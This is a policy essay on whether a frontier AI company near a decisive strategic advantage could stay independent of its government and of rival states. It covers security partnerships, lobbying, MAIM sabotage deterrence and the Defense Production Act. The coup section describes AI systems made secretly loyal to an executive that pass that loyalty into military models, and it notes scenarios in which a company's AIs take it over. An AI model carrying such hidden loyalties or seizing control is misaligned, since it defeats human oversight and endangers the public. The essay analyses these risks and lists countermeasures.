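As of late 2026, the companies seem to have lost much of the final say over release, although it is hard to know how much because the administration finalized its framework for frontier models in August without publishing it. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, observed in October that it was unclear even which models the framework covered. The government also wants the final say over military use. The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China* summarized a presidential memorandum of June 2026 as ensuring that no vendor could "pull the plug". The companies still mostly decide for themselves what to do with unreleased models.

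### Protection that brings control

Officials may find it easiest to influence those internal decisions through security, because the companies need help with it. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, argue that the federal government must treat the security of frontier labs as a national security responsibility rather than a private business decision. If officials are responsible for protecting a model from spies, they need some say over where it runs and who has access to it.

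How much control the government gains depends on the kind of protection. Rosen and Covino's *After Mythos* proposes standards for high-security data centres, which would give the government influence over where a lab can keep its best models. It also proposes a pilot scheme for secure inference (inference means running a trained model) and would let labs volunteer for threat detection by the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects government networks. Threat detection would help against Chinese hackers, but it could also let the agency see activity inside the lab, depending on what data the lab shared.

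The Institute for Progress wants labs to be able to reach Security Level 5, a standard meant to withstand attacks by the most capable states. Reaching it would require work on hardware, software, people, facilities and security operations, which make up most of a lab. The NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA would give companies better methods for finding weaknesses in their code. Sharing methods alone gives officials little control, but if they also certify the results, they can decide whether the lab is secure enough to continue.

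Vetting affects the staff most directly. The June memorandum told the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to form security partnerships with willing companies, and listed help with vetting employees as one form of assistance. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Trump memo pushes national-security agencies to move faster on AI* that the memorandum also told the FBI and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to build "deep, proactive" relationships with frontier labs. Khawam and Schnabel see vetting as a way to keep foreign researchers in their jobs. It could do that, but a company that relied on the government's checks would find it hard to keep someone who failed them.

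*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that federal agencies define hazard levels for AI models and the safeguards each level requires, and that independent examiners work inside the companies. The proposal is based on the oversight of large banks and nuclear plants. Examiners who see unreleased models would close the largest gap in the government's knowledge, even if they had no power to stop anything.

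Much of this help is voluntary, so a company could in principle accept it and still refuse an order, but refusing would be harder in practice. A lab that depends on the NSA to keep Chinese intelligence out cannot easily quarrel with the agency when its model is most worth stealing. Companies may also have their own reasons to cooperate. Just Security suggests that industry often joins voluntary schemes out of self-interest, and that Trump's order may empower the companies as well as the White House. A favoured lab might gain protection, contracts and a say in the rules its competitors must follow. Soft nationalization could then extend the lab's lead but give it less freedom in how to use it.

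Overly strict rules could also harm innovation and competitiveness, according to *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND study by Mitch, Malone and colleagues that draws on seven existing American security regimes. That risk gives officials a reason to stop short of full control, at least while they think a foreign rival is close.

### Stopping a project and directing it

Even so, the state's control might be shallow, because officials can stop a project much more easily than they can direct it. The government's actions in June 2026 support this view. They took two of the most capable American models offline worldwide for 18 days, and *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) called for something between those extremes. Axios described a "shadow AI policy" of interventions in particular companies without clear rules. Saif Khan, who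 advised the Biden administration on technology, said that officials had done no preparatory work and hired none of the experts they needed, according to PYMNTS. Without that preparation and expertise, officials would struggle to choose the next experiment in a lab whose own staff barely understood their model.

However, the power to stop a company may be enough to prevent a private exit. The company has to complete a long series of steps, while the government only has to block one essential step. If an 18-day order applied to a model's internal use as well as its release, it would use up almost a third of a two-month lead, the low end of Greenblatt's estimate. Officials can also use this power to steer the company in a crude way, by approving a release on condition that the company does something else, without understanding how the company will do it. In June the administration pressed OpenAI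 to limit a new model to government-approved partners.

Officials are also trying to learn. In early October the White House launched a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, partly to protect the public's interests, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*. A task force is far from able to run a lab, but it might be able to recognize when one needs to be stopped.

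A more serious weakness is that officials cannot stop what they do not know about. The America First Policy Institute calls undisclosed models a loophole in the June policies, since the most capable systems are those that companies have just finished training and nobody outside has seen. Cloud providers could narrow this gap because they supply many of the computers that labs use. The Cairo Review reports that Amazon's cloud business alerted officials in June to a possible way around an Anthropic model's safeguards. But that model was already public, and a cloud provider would have much less to report about a lab that kept its best system to itself and ran it in its own data centres.

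## The view that a company could stay in charge to the end

A company with a large lead might keep control because it moves too fast for the government to respond, or because officials do not realize what it has built. It might also keep control because officials need it too much to intervene, even if they understand the danger and have months to act.

### What officials would have to give up

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described the basis of this dependence in January 2026. He said AI companies control large data centres, train the frontier models and know best how to use them, and some are in daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of people. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he ranked AI companies just after authoritarian governments as a source of risk.

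The US government has much less expertise. Its main testing body for AI models, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the Commerce Department. Kahn (2026) pointed out in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* that the center's experts do not necessarily have access to classified information or the advanced hacking skills found in the intelligence agencies. Officials who want to know what a new model can do therefore rely heavily on the company that made it.

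Armed forces could come to rely on the companies even more. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how a lab far ahead of its competitors could become both the main supplier of the AI that designs weapons and the only organization competent to check that AI. Shutting down such a lab would weaken the army that was supposed to enforce the shutdown. Unlike Lockheed Martin, which has one main customer, a frontier lab sells to businesses and consumers around the world, so it would not need the army's money.

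The bargaining power this gives a company depends on how capable the next best model is. In the spring of 2026 the White House stopped Anthropic from giving more companies access to Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. The government risked little because OpenAI had a model that was almost as capable, according to tests by OpenAI and the British government's AI Security Institute. A company near a decisive strategic advantage would have no such competitor, so the government would lose far more if the company stopped cooperating.

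However, officials would have far more to fear from the company, and they would depend on its models, not its executives. A government that cannot do without a model has a strong reason to ensure that nobody else can withhold it. Bostrom thinks AGI companies may be easier to nationalize than defence contractors, which protect themselves by lobbying, hiring former officials and spreading their factories across important political districts. An AI company can also lobby and hire former officials, but it employs few people for its size, and voters may blame it for destroying jobs. The government would also be tempted to take its enormous profits. Dependence therefore protects a company much better against closure than against a takeover, especially once AI systems do most of the research.

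### The signing that Trump called off

The best-known case of the industry's influence is an executive order that President Trump was due to sign on 21 May 2026. He had invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to the ceremony. The White House called it off about three hours before it was to begin, when some executives were already in the air.

The order was mild, at least in the leaked draft that Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) discuss in *AI Governance by Phone Call*. Most of the draft directed the government to strengthen its own computer networks. Developers could choose to give officials access to a powerful model up to 90 days before release, so that officials could find and fix weaknesses the model might exploit. The draft explicitly ruled out a licensing system.

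David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was Trump's AI adviser until March, had seen the draft and at first indicated that he could accept it. The Decoder's *Trump pulls AI safety order after last-minute calls* reports that he changed his mind late on Wednesday and called Trump on Thursday morning without telling even his own staff. Elon Musk and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg also called. All three warned that government reviews could slow American AI development, and Sacks feared that a voluntary system would become compulsory in practice. Semafor attributed their success partly to sympathetic officials at the National Economic Council and in the vice president's office.

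A handful of people who could phone the president undid weeks of negotiation between government agencies. This is evidence of leverage, but there are several reasons not to conclude too much from it.

Trump may not have needed much persuading. A source told Axios that the main reason for the delay was that he "just hates regulation", and accounts differ on whether Musk and Zuckerberg reached him before or after he announced his decision. The industry was also divided. Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the companies most likely to gain a dangerous lead, had both indicated that they favoured the voluntary tests. They were on the losing side, so the episode provides little evidence about whether either could stop an order that the president wanted.

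The victory also lasted only 12 days. On 2 June, Trump privately signed a very similar order. The two notable changes, according to the Washington lobbying firm BGR, were a review period cut from 90 days to 30 and a formal role for the commerce secretary. Sean Cooksey, a managing director at BGR and formerly Vice President Vance's counsel, concluded that Sacks had prevailed at first but lost in the end. The 18-day shutdown of two leading models began later that month.

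The industry had more lasting success in September, when Trump and a group of AI executives signed a one-page safety accord at a White House lunch. Zuckerberg came up with the idea and circulated the draft, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). The accord lists four layers of safety controls for companies to adopt but sets no deadline or penalties. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

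Lobbying seems to work best when a company wants the government to do nothing and the president already agrees. A company near a decisive strategic advantage could probably use lobbying to delay a decision by days or weeks. That delay might matter a great deal during a fast takeoff, when a few weeks could be a large part of the company's lead. It would matter much less if officials could stop the company first and negotiate afterwards, as they did in June.

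### Shares, courts and voters

Anthropic has made it very hard for shareholders to take control of the company. According to its October 2026 filing to go public, a trust elects a majority of the board, and its trustees may not directly hold company stock. On almost every other matter, a single share, which the seven co-founders hold through a company, carries 50.1% of the vote. If the government acquired half of the other shares, as Senator Sanders's plan might allow, it would have only about a quarter of the votes. But a law that took the shares could also change the voting rules.

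This structure would help with a private exit because investors could not easily overrule the founders, though they might object if the company stopped selling its best model and moved its computers to safety research. It offers no protection against a government order, however, because officials do not need votes to restrict a model or cut off a supply of chips. It also leaves officials with only a few people to persuade or threaten.

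Courts give a company more protection against the state. A company can sue the government, as Anthropic did in 2026, and a judge can suspend an order while the case continues. A company with a short lead would need that suspension, because a final ruling might come too late.

Public opinion would probably favour the government. A poll of Republican voters published in May 2026 by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, found that 79% wanted the government to test AI models before release and 87% wanted it to have the power to block models that threaten national security. The institute has a clear interest in that result, but other evidence is consistent with it. Kahn reports that more than 60 of Trump's supporters, including his former adviser Steve Bannon, had just urged him to require tests and government approval. In November the White House cancelled a technology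 panel that included Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang, after midterm results that Rowe (2026) described as anti-AI in *White House cancels tech panel including Zuckerberg and Huang*.

A company that cured diseases or made its users richer might become much more popular. But it would have to release its technology widely to do so, while staying in charge to the end may require it to keep its best systems to itself.

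### Could a small group get far enough ahead?

All of this assumes that one company can gain a decisive lead. *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)* (Sotala, 2016) traces the classic picture of such a lead to Bostrom. In that picture, AI improves so abruptly that whoever has it first quickly becomes unbeatable. Critics replied that progress would probably be gradual and spread among many projects. They argued that no project could innovate faster than the rest of the world combined, and that the others would unite against a leader.

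Years before *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo tried to show that a company could win even in a soft takeoff. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019), he accepted Paul Christiano's suggestion that the future would resemble the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times faster. He argued that a 30-year technological lead had often been enough to defeat everyone else. Germany in 1939, for example, could probably have beaten the entire world of 1910. At that faster pace, a lead of 3 years to about 4 months should have the same effect.

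A project could get such a lead by using everyone else's published discoveries and keeping its own private, so it would not have to out-innovate the world. Kokotajlo thought research would speed up more than leaks and spying would. Even with spies in the Manhattan Project, the Soviet Union needed four more years to build its own bomb. He also thought investors would let a company go for years without profits. He gave at least a 30% chance that a single project would become able to take a decisive strategic advantage.

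In one example, he equated a six-month lead with 15 to 150 years during the Industrial Revolution, but if progress were 10 to 100 times faster, six months would equal only 5 to 50 years. By his own standard, a six-month lead would be enough only if progress were at least 60 times faster.

Kokotajlo later found a more serious mistake himself. He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time, as he explained in his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. If everyone innovates ten times faster, a company needs ten times as many private ideas to stay one year ahead.

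The arithmetic shows how much this matters. Let *r* be the number of useful ideas the world produces in a year before takeoff, and *s* the factor by which progress then speeds up. A decisive lead lasts 30/*s* years, and each of those years contains *s* × *r* ideas:

ideas needed = (30/*s*) × (*s* × *r*) = 30*r*

However fast takeoff is, the company needs 30 years' worth of ideas at the pace before takeoff. If it starts one year ahead, its private stock of ideas has to grow thirtyfold. If it starts two to nine months ahead, Greenblatt's range for a leading company acting alone, the stock has to grow 40- to 180-fold. These numbers are illustrative because the 30-year figure is a rough historical guess.

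Whether a company could stay in charge to the end depends mainly on how much of its progress comes from its own work. Kokotajlo compared two projects to identical cars joining a motorway three seconds apart. If each accelerates under its own power, the distance between them grows but they stay three seconds apart. If a strong wind, representing public research, pushes both cars, the gap in seconds shrinks. Kokotajlo still thought a company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be able to win. Public research also matters less as labs publish less and their own AI systems do more of the research.

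Christiano agreed that a major country could pull ahead in this way, but doubted that a company could. Kokotajlo replied that he imagined a company taking over the US government through lobbying and activism, enhanced by its technology, and perhaps some dirty tricks, rather than going to war with it. He usually assumed that the company's own AI systems had already taken over the company. The calls of May 2026 were very ordinary lobbying by comparison, but they show why a company would not have to outfight the state if it could persuade a few people at the top.

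### An investor-owned company under ordinary law

In *Open Global Investment*, Bostrom describes a company that stays private by obeying the state. Anyone in the world, including foreign governments, could buy shares, though any one country might be limited to 20%. The host government could still block dangerous products, vet staff and halt development until the company met safety standards. But it would promise not to nationalize the company, tax it punitively or force foreign investors to sell.

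Bostrom knows that governments break promises, so he suggests backing a promise not to seize the company with treaties, overseas holding companies for some of its intellectual property, and copies of the model weights abroad. The data centres might also need regular cryptographic messages from a group of countries to keep running. If enough of those countries objected to a seizure, they could shut the computers down by withholding their messages. His main protection is that rich and politically powerful shareholders would have a personal reason to oppose confiscation.

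He also argues that this would be fairer to the world than an American government project. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. Worldwide share ownership scores perhaps 0.90 to 0.92. A project that all Americans owned equally would score about 0.96, because the other 95.8% of humanity would own nothing. However, this comparison leaves out control. Anthropic's structure offers the public a share of the profits but almost no say in how the company uses its models.

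Some of these protections could easily backfire. Keeping copies of the weights in several countries would give spies more places to steal them from, and American officials might see a foreign off switch as a reason to intervene early. The switch would also be useless against a government that only wanted the company to stop, since using it would stop the company.

Bostrom calls his model basically the status quo and says in the paper's preamble that he does not hold it with great conviction. The model could plausibly keep a company privately owned for a long time, but the company would share control with the government. Bostrom wants both to have significant power, in what he calls a kind of dual veto. For a fast takeoff, he suggests regular meetings with senior officials, government representatives inside the company, or a board that monitors the company continuously.

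### Success would itself be dangerous

A company that could defy its own government might also be able to replace it. Aschenbrenner feared that AI would let an executive stage a coup without help from the company's employees. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that AI could also replace the soldiers, civil servants and workers on whom even dictators depend today.

One of their scenarios begins with a company that automates AI research and then replaces all its employees. It raises trillions of dollars and builds factories and general-purpose robots. The government, worried about monopoly power, tries to break the company up. In response, the chief executive orders the robots to build an army of tiny drones, uses them against key military and government officials, and declares himself head of state. He need not have planned this from the start, as long as he had the means to do it when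 the government intervened.

A company leader could also take power without building an army. He might order the AI systems that do the company's research to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation could pass the loyalty on to later ones, including systems bought by the armed forces, which would then obey him in a crisis. The armed forces would test what they bought, but the company might be the only organization able to find the hidden loyalty. He might not need to control all of the armed forces. Past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could stop other forces from intervening.

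The company's bargaining advantages would therefore help with a coup as well. If the army relies on the company's models, the company has a way into the army's systems, and if nobody else understands those models, nobody else can check them. Forethought stresses that these dangers require AI far beyond what existed in 2025, and that hiding a secret loyalty in a prominent model would have been very difficult that year. This is much less reassuring about a company near a decisive strategic advantage, which would probably have AI that advanced.

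The objection applies more strongly to some kinds of resistance than to others. A company that keeps its freedom because the army needs its software could lose that freedom when a competitor catches up, and it may have no means of governing anyone. But a company that could hold off the police, the army and foreign saboteurs would have most of what it needed to rule.

The company's leaders might choose not to take over. Kokotajlo suggested in 2019 that a project with well-aligned AI could decline to take over the world and instead help the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorized AGI projects. Some leaders may act this way, but if the public misjudged their character, it would have no way to correct the mistake. Davidson and his co-authors suspect that many people who would not set out to seize power would do so if they found themselves able to, so good behaviour beforehand proves little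 about what a leader would do then. Amodei has said that he is "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with how much power AI companies are concentrating (Fortune, 2026).

Defenders of private control can reply that a government could misuse the same technology. Davidson and his co-authors agree, and advise governments not to centralize AI development unless other risks make it necessary. This is a good argument against a government takeover, but it does not make a company that nobody can stop any safer.

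Technical safeguards would reduce the danger more directly. A company could train its models to refuse to help with coups, let outsiders examine them for secret loyalties, and set up security that even senior executives could not bypass. It could share its most powerful capabilities with several independent groups, and the armed forces could buy AI from more than one supplier. These measures would have to be in place before the models could help much with a coup. But a company that adopted them in earnest would lose much of its ability to surprise or defy the government.

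### Acting with the state's consent

A company could avoid this problem by asking the government for permission. It would tell officials what it had built, agree with them on how to use its lead, and accept that they could stop it. The government could protect the company's model weights and hold back its competitors, giving the company more time for safety work. The company would still do the work and make most of the technical decisions, but it would no longer have the final say.

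Government permission would answer the objection only if officials understood what they were agreeing to and could later withdraw it. Permission would mean little if the company had misled the government, or if the government no longer dared to refuse. Officials' power to withdraw permission might also shrink as the company's lead grew, so from early on they would need people inside the company and some way to shut down its computers.

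Permission would also have to last through a private exit, which could take months or years. A company whose plan relied on one president's approval could lose that approval after a few phone calls, as the supporters of the May order did. Approval from Congress would be more durable, but it would take longer to get and would make the plan public.

The US government has been much readier to let companies build AI than to help them slow down. In September 2026, Amodei called on the leading companies to slow their development of AI. At the end of that month, Trump promised to "never stifle the growth" of the technology and praised the industry's "self-policing" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives*). This would have pleased a company that wanted to keep building, but one that wanted to use its lead to stop a dangerous race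 would have needed the government to restrain its competitors, and Trump offered only a voluntary accord.

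## The view that rival states would act first

A host government that trusts or depends on its leading AI company might leave it alone, but foreign governments would have much less reason to. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argued that no great power would let a rival turn a lead in AI into lasting dominance. They expected states to sabotage a rival's project before it got that far, and called the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

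### Why a rival would not wait

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think a rival would fear the project whether it succeeded or failed. If the developers kept control of a superintelligence, their country might use it to invent weapons that defeat nuclear deterrence, and could then dictate terms to everyone else. If they lost control, the AI might threaten every country. Proof that the developers could control their system would remove only the second fear, and would probably make the first worse.

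Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, doubt that American promises to use a superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would reassure Russia. They also expect the lead to widen suddenly once AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors, which they call an intelligence recursion. A country that was only months ahead could then leave the others far behind and might become able to block any later attack, so a rival would have to act early.

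David Abecassis's *Refining MAIM* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025) describes a plan that starts with covert sabotage and escalates to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on AI facilities, and finally wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Each step gives the other side a chance to back down and shows that the attacker is willing to go further.

Hendrycks and his co-authors present this partly as a proposal and partly as a description of the current situation. Intelligence agencies and military hackers already have the job of spying on rivals' technology and preparing to disrupt it. Frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres so large and hot that companies cannot easily hide them underground. Security at most labs is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Fixing these weaknesses would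 take time and money that a developer needs for the race.

These points show that states could disrupt a leading project, but not that they have decided to. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an early 2026 essay for the research organization RAND, Mazarr judged that neither Washington nor Beijing yet thought in these terms. Most reports suggested that Chinese experts saw the competition as gradual and did not see a moment of profound disadvantage approaching.

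### Why private ownership would not help

Rival states fear what the AI can do and care little who owns the company that built it. An AI that escaped from a private lab would be just as dangerous as one that escaped from an army.

A rival would probably also treat the company as an arm of its host state. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) points out that the US government could buy strategic capabilities from a company that remained independent, and had already made military AI awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The government might also draw closer to the companies later. Even if it did neither, foreign governments might believe that it had. When Google DeepMind's AlphaGo became better than any human at Go, Chinese military researchers consistently linked the company's abilities to American state power. These researchers did not make decisions about war, but they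 would almost certainly make the same link for a superintelligence, especially after the security partnerships that Trump ordered in June 2026.

Even if it believed that the company was independent, the rival could not rely on a promise from the company to use its lead only to make AI safe. The host government could seize the lab the following week, or the company's leaders could change their minds.

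The company's location protects it, because anyone who attacks a data centre in Texas is attacking the United States and has to expect American retaliation. But the company could lose its independence in return for this protection. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), expects the US government to take a more active part in AI development if China starts attacking it, so even a failed attack might end a private exit.

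### The choice as a small game

A simple model shows when an attack would make sense to a rival. Let *p* be the chance that the project, if nobody stops it, ends with the rival dominated or with an AI that no one controls, and let *L* be the rival's loss in that case. An attack has a direct cost *D*, such as sanctions and lost trade, and a chance *r* of starting a war that would cost the rival *W*. If the attack would certainly end the project, the rival does better to attack when

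*D* + *r* × *W* < *p* × *L*

The table shows how sure the rival must be of the danger before it attacks. For illustration, the loss from the project is 100, from the attack itself 10 and from war 200, since a war between nuclear powers might be even worse than domination. In the last column, the attack removes only half the danger because the company can rebuild, which halves the right-hand side of the inequality.

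| Chance that the attack starts a war | Expected cost of attacking | Attack if *p* is above (project ended) | Attack if *p* is above (danger halved) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | 20% | 40% |
| 20% | 50 | 50% | Never |
| 50% | 110 | Never | Never |

If the rival fears war enough, it holds back even when it is certain the project will succeed. The same fear explains why it would start with covert methods. A hidden cyberattack may reduce the danger only slightly, but it is much less likely than a missile strike to start a war.

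Patell and Guest list three of the doubts that enter the rival's estimate of *p*: whether a decisive strategic advantage is possible at all, whether the United States is on track to get one, and whether it would use one to threaten the rival's survival. A rival that put these at 60%, 50% and 50% would see a 15% chance of the worst outcome, which is below every threshold in the table. If it also saw a further 10% chance that the developers would lose control, the total of 25% would lead it to attack in the most favourable case. American promises of good behaviour could reduce the 15% but not the 10%.

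Delaney has estimated the probabilities in a similar chain of reasoning, with China as the rival. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone gets superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60% chance that Chinese attacks will delay American AI by at least six months, and if they do, a 60% chance that the United States will back down. The chance of all three is about 25%. However, the delay alone could be enough to prevent a private exit. Its chance is 42%, and six months could use up most or all of a lead like those Greenblatt described, at least over a Chinese competitor that nobody had sabotaged.

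These are one researcher's judgements. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) concluded that a preventive war over AGI was unlikely. They thought a state was more likely to start one to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop another state from getting AGI. This is compatible with Delaney's 42%, which includes cyberattacks and sabotage that fall well short of war.

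In a real race, each side can attack the other. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, modelled the United States and China as players in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by acting selfishly although both would gain from cooperating. Mutual cooperation produced the most economic growth, but mutual sabotage was the equilibrium. Adding powerful new weapons and the option of a pre-emptive strike increased instability. Cooperation became more plausible when the model included dangers shared by both countries, such as misaligned AI. The results depend on the payoffs Root chose, but they suggest that fear of losing control could make states more willing both to negotiate and to attack.

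### Could a rival tell when to strike?

Deterrence works best when the other side knows which act will bring a response. In nuclear deterrence, that act is a nuclear attack. Hendrycks suggests that the equivalent for AI might be thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research. Abecassis objects that this is about as late as a rival could react, because a company might need only small changes to turn systems that write software into systems that design their own successors.

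Progress towards that point may also come in steps each too small to justify a war. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, call this the salami-slicing problem. If American companies improve their models a little every month, it is hard to say which improvement should alarm China.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a vague threat can still work. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without specifying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tested that threshold by taking down the US power grid. They add that governments could clarify their limits through regular talks, and that, by most projections, an intelligence recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence.

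This answer is reasonable for two governments but less convincing when a private company runs the project. Someone who attacks a power grid knows that it is an attack, but a company training its next model may not know that it is close to a limit that Beijing mentioned to Washington in a confidential meeting. Its own government may not know how far the company has got.

China would also have to see what the company was doing. Jason Ross Arnold argued in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that states can count chips and data centres but may miss better algorithms. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, surprised senior American officials in January 2025 with a model that needed far less computing power than they expected. A state that missed such an advance might act too late. Another might attack needlessly because a rival was stockpiling chips for an ordinary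 cloud service.

A company that relied on better software and chips it already had would be the least exposed to outside suppliers and the hardest to watch.

Hendrycks and his co-authors hope that the threat of sabotage will persuade states to accept inspections. Abecassis finds this circular, because a state cannot credibly threaten to punish what it cannot see, and it needs the inspections to see it. The state could instead make a threat unrelated to AI, but that would be blackmail, and a great power would have good reason to resist it.

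### Delay and retaliation

Sabotage may only slow a project down. Developers save copies of a model during training, so after an attack they can return to the last good one. According to Abecassis, even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have. He also says he has not seen sabotage halt AI development in the tabletop exercises he knows of. Mazarr doubts that the United States or China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons.

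Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage can be useful even if it doesn't stop a project for good. It forces the developer to spend money on protection and signals that worse may follow. If the developer carries on anyway, its rivals learn how determined it is.

The objection casts much more doubt on whether MAIM can prevent superintelligence than on whether it endangers a single company. The United States could continue after a six-month delay, but the same delay might eliminate a six-month lead that a company had planned to spend on safety research.

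Fear of retaliation offers the company more protection. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a cyberattack that was damaging enough. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war, especially if they thought their attack would probably fail. The United States could strengthen that fear by promising massive retaliation, but that would make any attack that still happened more dangerous.

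Much of this disagreement concerns how closely MAIM resembles mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff of the Cold War. Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses its logic, because each side constantly threatens to strike first, whereas nuclear peace rested on each side's ability to retaliate, so that neither could gain by striking first. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that the two differ, and compare MAIM to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme, which relied on pre-emption rather than retaliation.

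Iran's case shows that a state can repeatedly damage another's programme without waiting for proof that a weapon is ready. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, while China would be attacking a country that has thousands.

A rival might also have less to fear from superintelligence than Hendrycks and his co-authors assume. The political scientist James Fearon, writing in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), expects that AGI will not let a country destroy a well-prepared opponent's nuclear forces in one strike or build a perfect defence against them. No one could test such a plan in advance, and the opponent could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and keep its control systems off any network. Karl Mueller, in the same collection, replies in effect that a mistaken fear of a disarming strike could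 still start a war, because leaders act on what they believe.

### Reasons to strike early and reasons to hide

A state may attack while it is still unsure of the threat if waiting would make an attack less effective. Suppose a rival sees a 30% chance of disaster and has an attack that would remove 90% of the danger. In the game above, the attack is worth 0.3 × 0.9 × 100 = 27. A year later, the rival might put the chance at 50%, but if the company has protected its data centres by then, an attack would remove only half the danger and be worth 0.5 × 0.5 × 100 = 25. The rival would be more certain of the threat but have slightly less reason to attack.

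Arnold fears that each side will reason this way and expect the other to do the same. A country that thinks its rival is about to attack may attack first. It also has a strong incentive to hide its progress, perhaps with false information, which makes its rival's estimates even less accurate. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues warned that the outcome could be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that because AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, two states could go to war, each believing it would win.

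Hendrycks and Khoja think critics blame MAIM for dangers that come from the race itself. In their view, states with poor information and no agreed rules would be tempted to attack even if nobody had proposed a theory of deterrence. They seem right that states would be afraid anyway, but it is less clear that public preparations for sabotage would calm that fear, since rivals would struggle to tell whether a state that practises disabling data centres wants stability or victory.

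A rival state that discovered a company's hidden project late would have little time for warnings or small acts of sabotage and might go straight to a severe attack, so secrecy may be less safe than the company might think.

### What stability would require

This kind of standoff can last only if security keeps out criminals but not rival states, the condition that Barnett and Scher set. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worried that if projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, deterrence would depend on the threat of missile strikes alone, which would be dangerously unstable.

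Delaney notes that anyone who prefers MAIM to an American race should advise against security strong enough to keep out the most capable states. American policy is moving the other way, since the government has offered to help protect the labs. Hardly any company would agree to limit its security like this, because Chinese agents who can sabotage a lab can probably also steal from it, although China might have too few chips to make full use of stolen model weights.

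Some researchers would rather make attacks pointless. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that both disperse and protect their infrastructure. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also propose deterring conflict through resilience. Mazarr's case depends on superintelligence arriving gradually and unevenly, so that no country faces sudden defeat. He considers it unlikely that a company would come close to a decisive strategic advantage, but if one did, better protection could frighten a rival into acting sooner.

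Abecassis would set the limits much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in large data centres. Rivals could monitor these more easily than research inside a lab. The limits would be meant to prevent advanced AI altogether, so a company would reach them long before it had a lead it could use.

The United States could also try to convince its rivals that it would not use a decisive advantage against them. Patell and Guest see two main difficulties. The gains from breaking such a promise might be far larger than any penalty a country could accept beforehand, and its leaders or their aims might change once they had the power. They suggest, among other things, writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that govern an AI's behavior. A company could do this itself, but a rival would need a way to check that the model followed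 those rules and that nobody could remove them later.

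## Whether the US government has the legal power to take control

The president has little authority of his own over private property, so almost everything the government could do to a leading AI company depends on powers that Congress has already granted. Because Congress has never passed a law about companies near a decisive strategic advantage, officials would have to rely on laws about wartime production, exports, foreign threats and government purchasing.

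### The Defense Production Act

The broadest of these laws is the Defense Production Act (DPA), which Congress passed in September 1950 to help the Truman administration supply the Korean War. It originally had seven parts, called titles. Title II let the president requisition property, and would be the obvious basis for taking over an AI company today if it were still in force. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, Congress let it expire in 1953, along with the titles on wages and prices, labour disputes and private credit. Titles I, III and VII remain.

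Title I of the Defense Production Act gives the government the power to compel companies. Agencies mostly use it to have their orders filled first, so an AI company might have to run the Pentagon's requests before anyone else's, on the same model that its other customers use. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) calls this authority well established.

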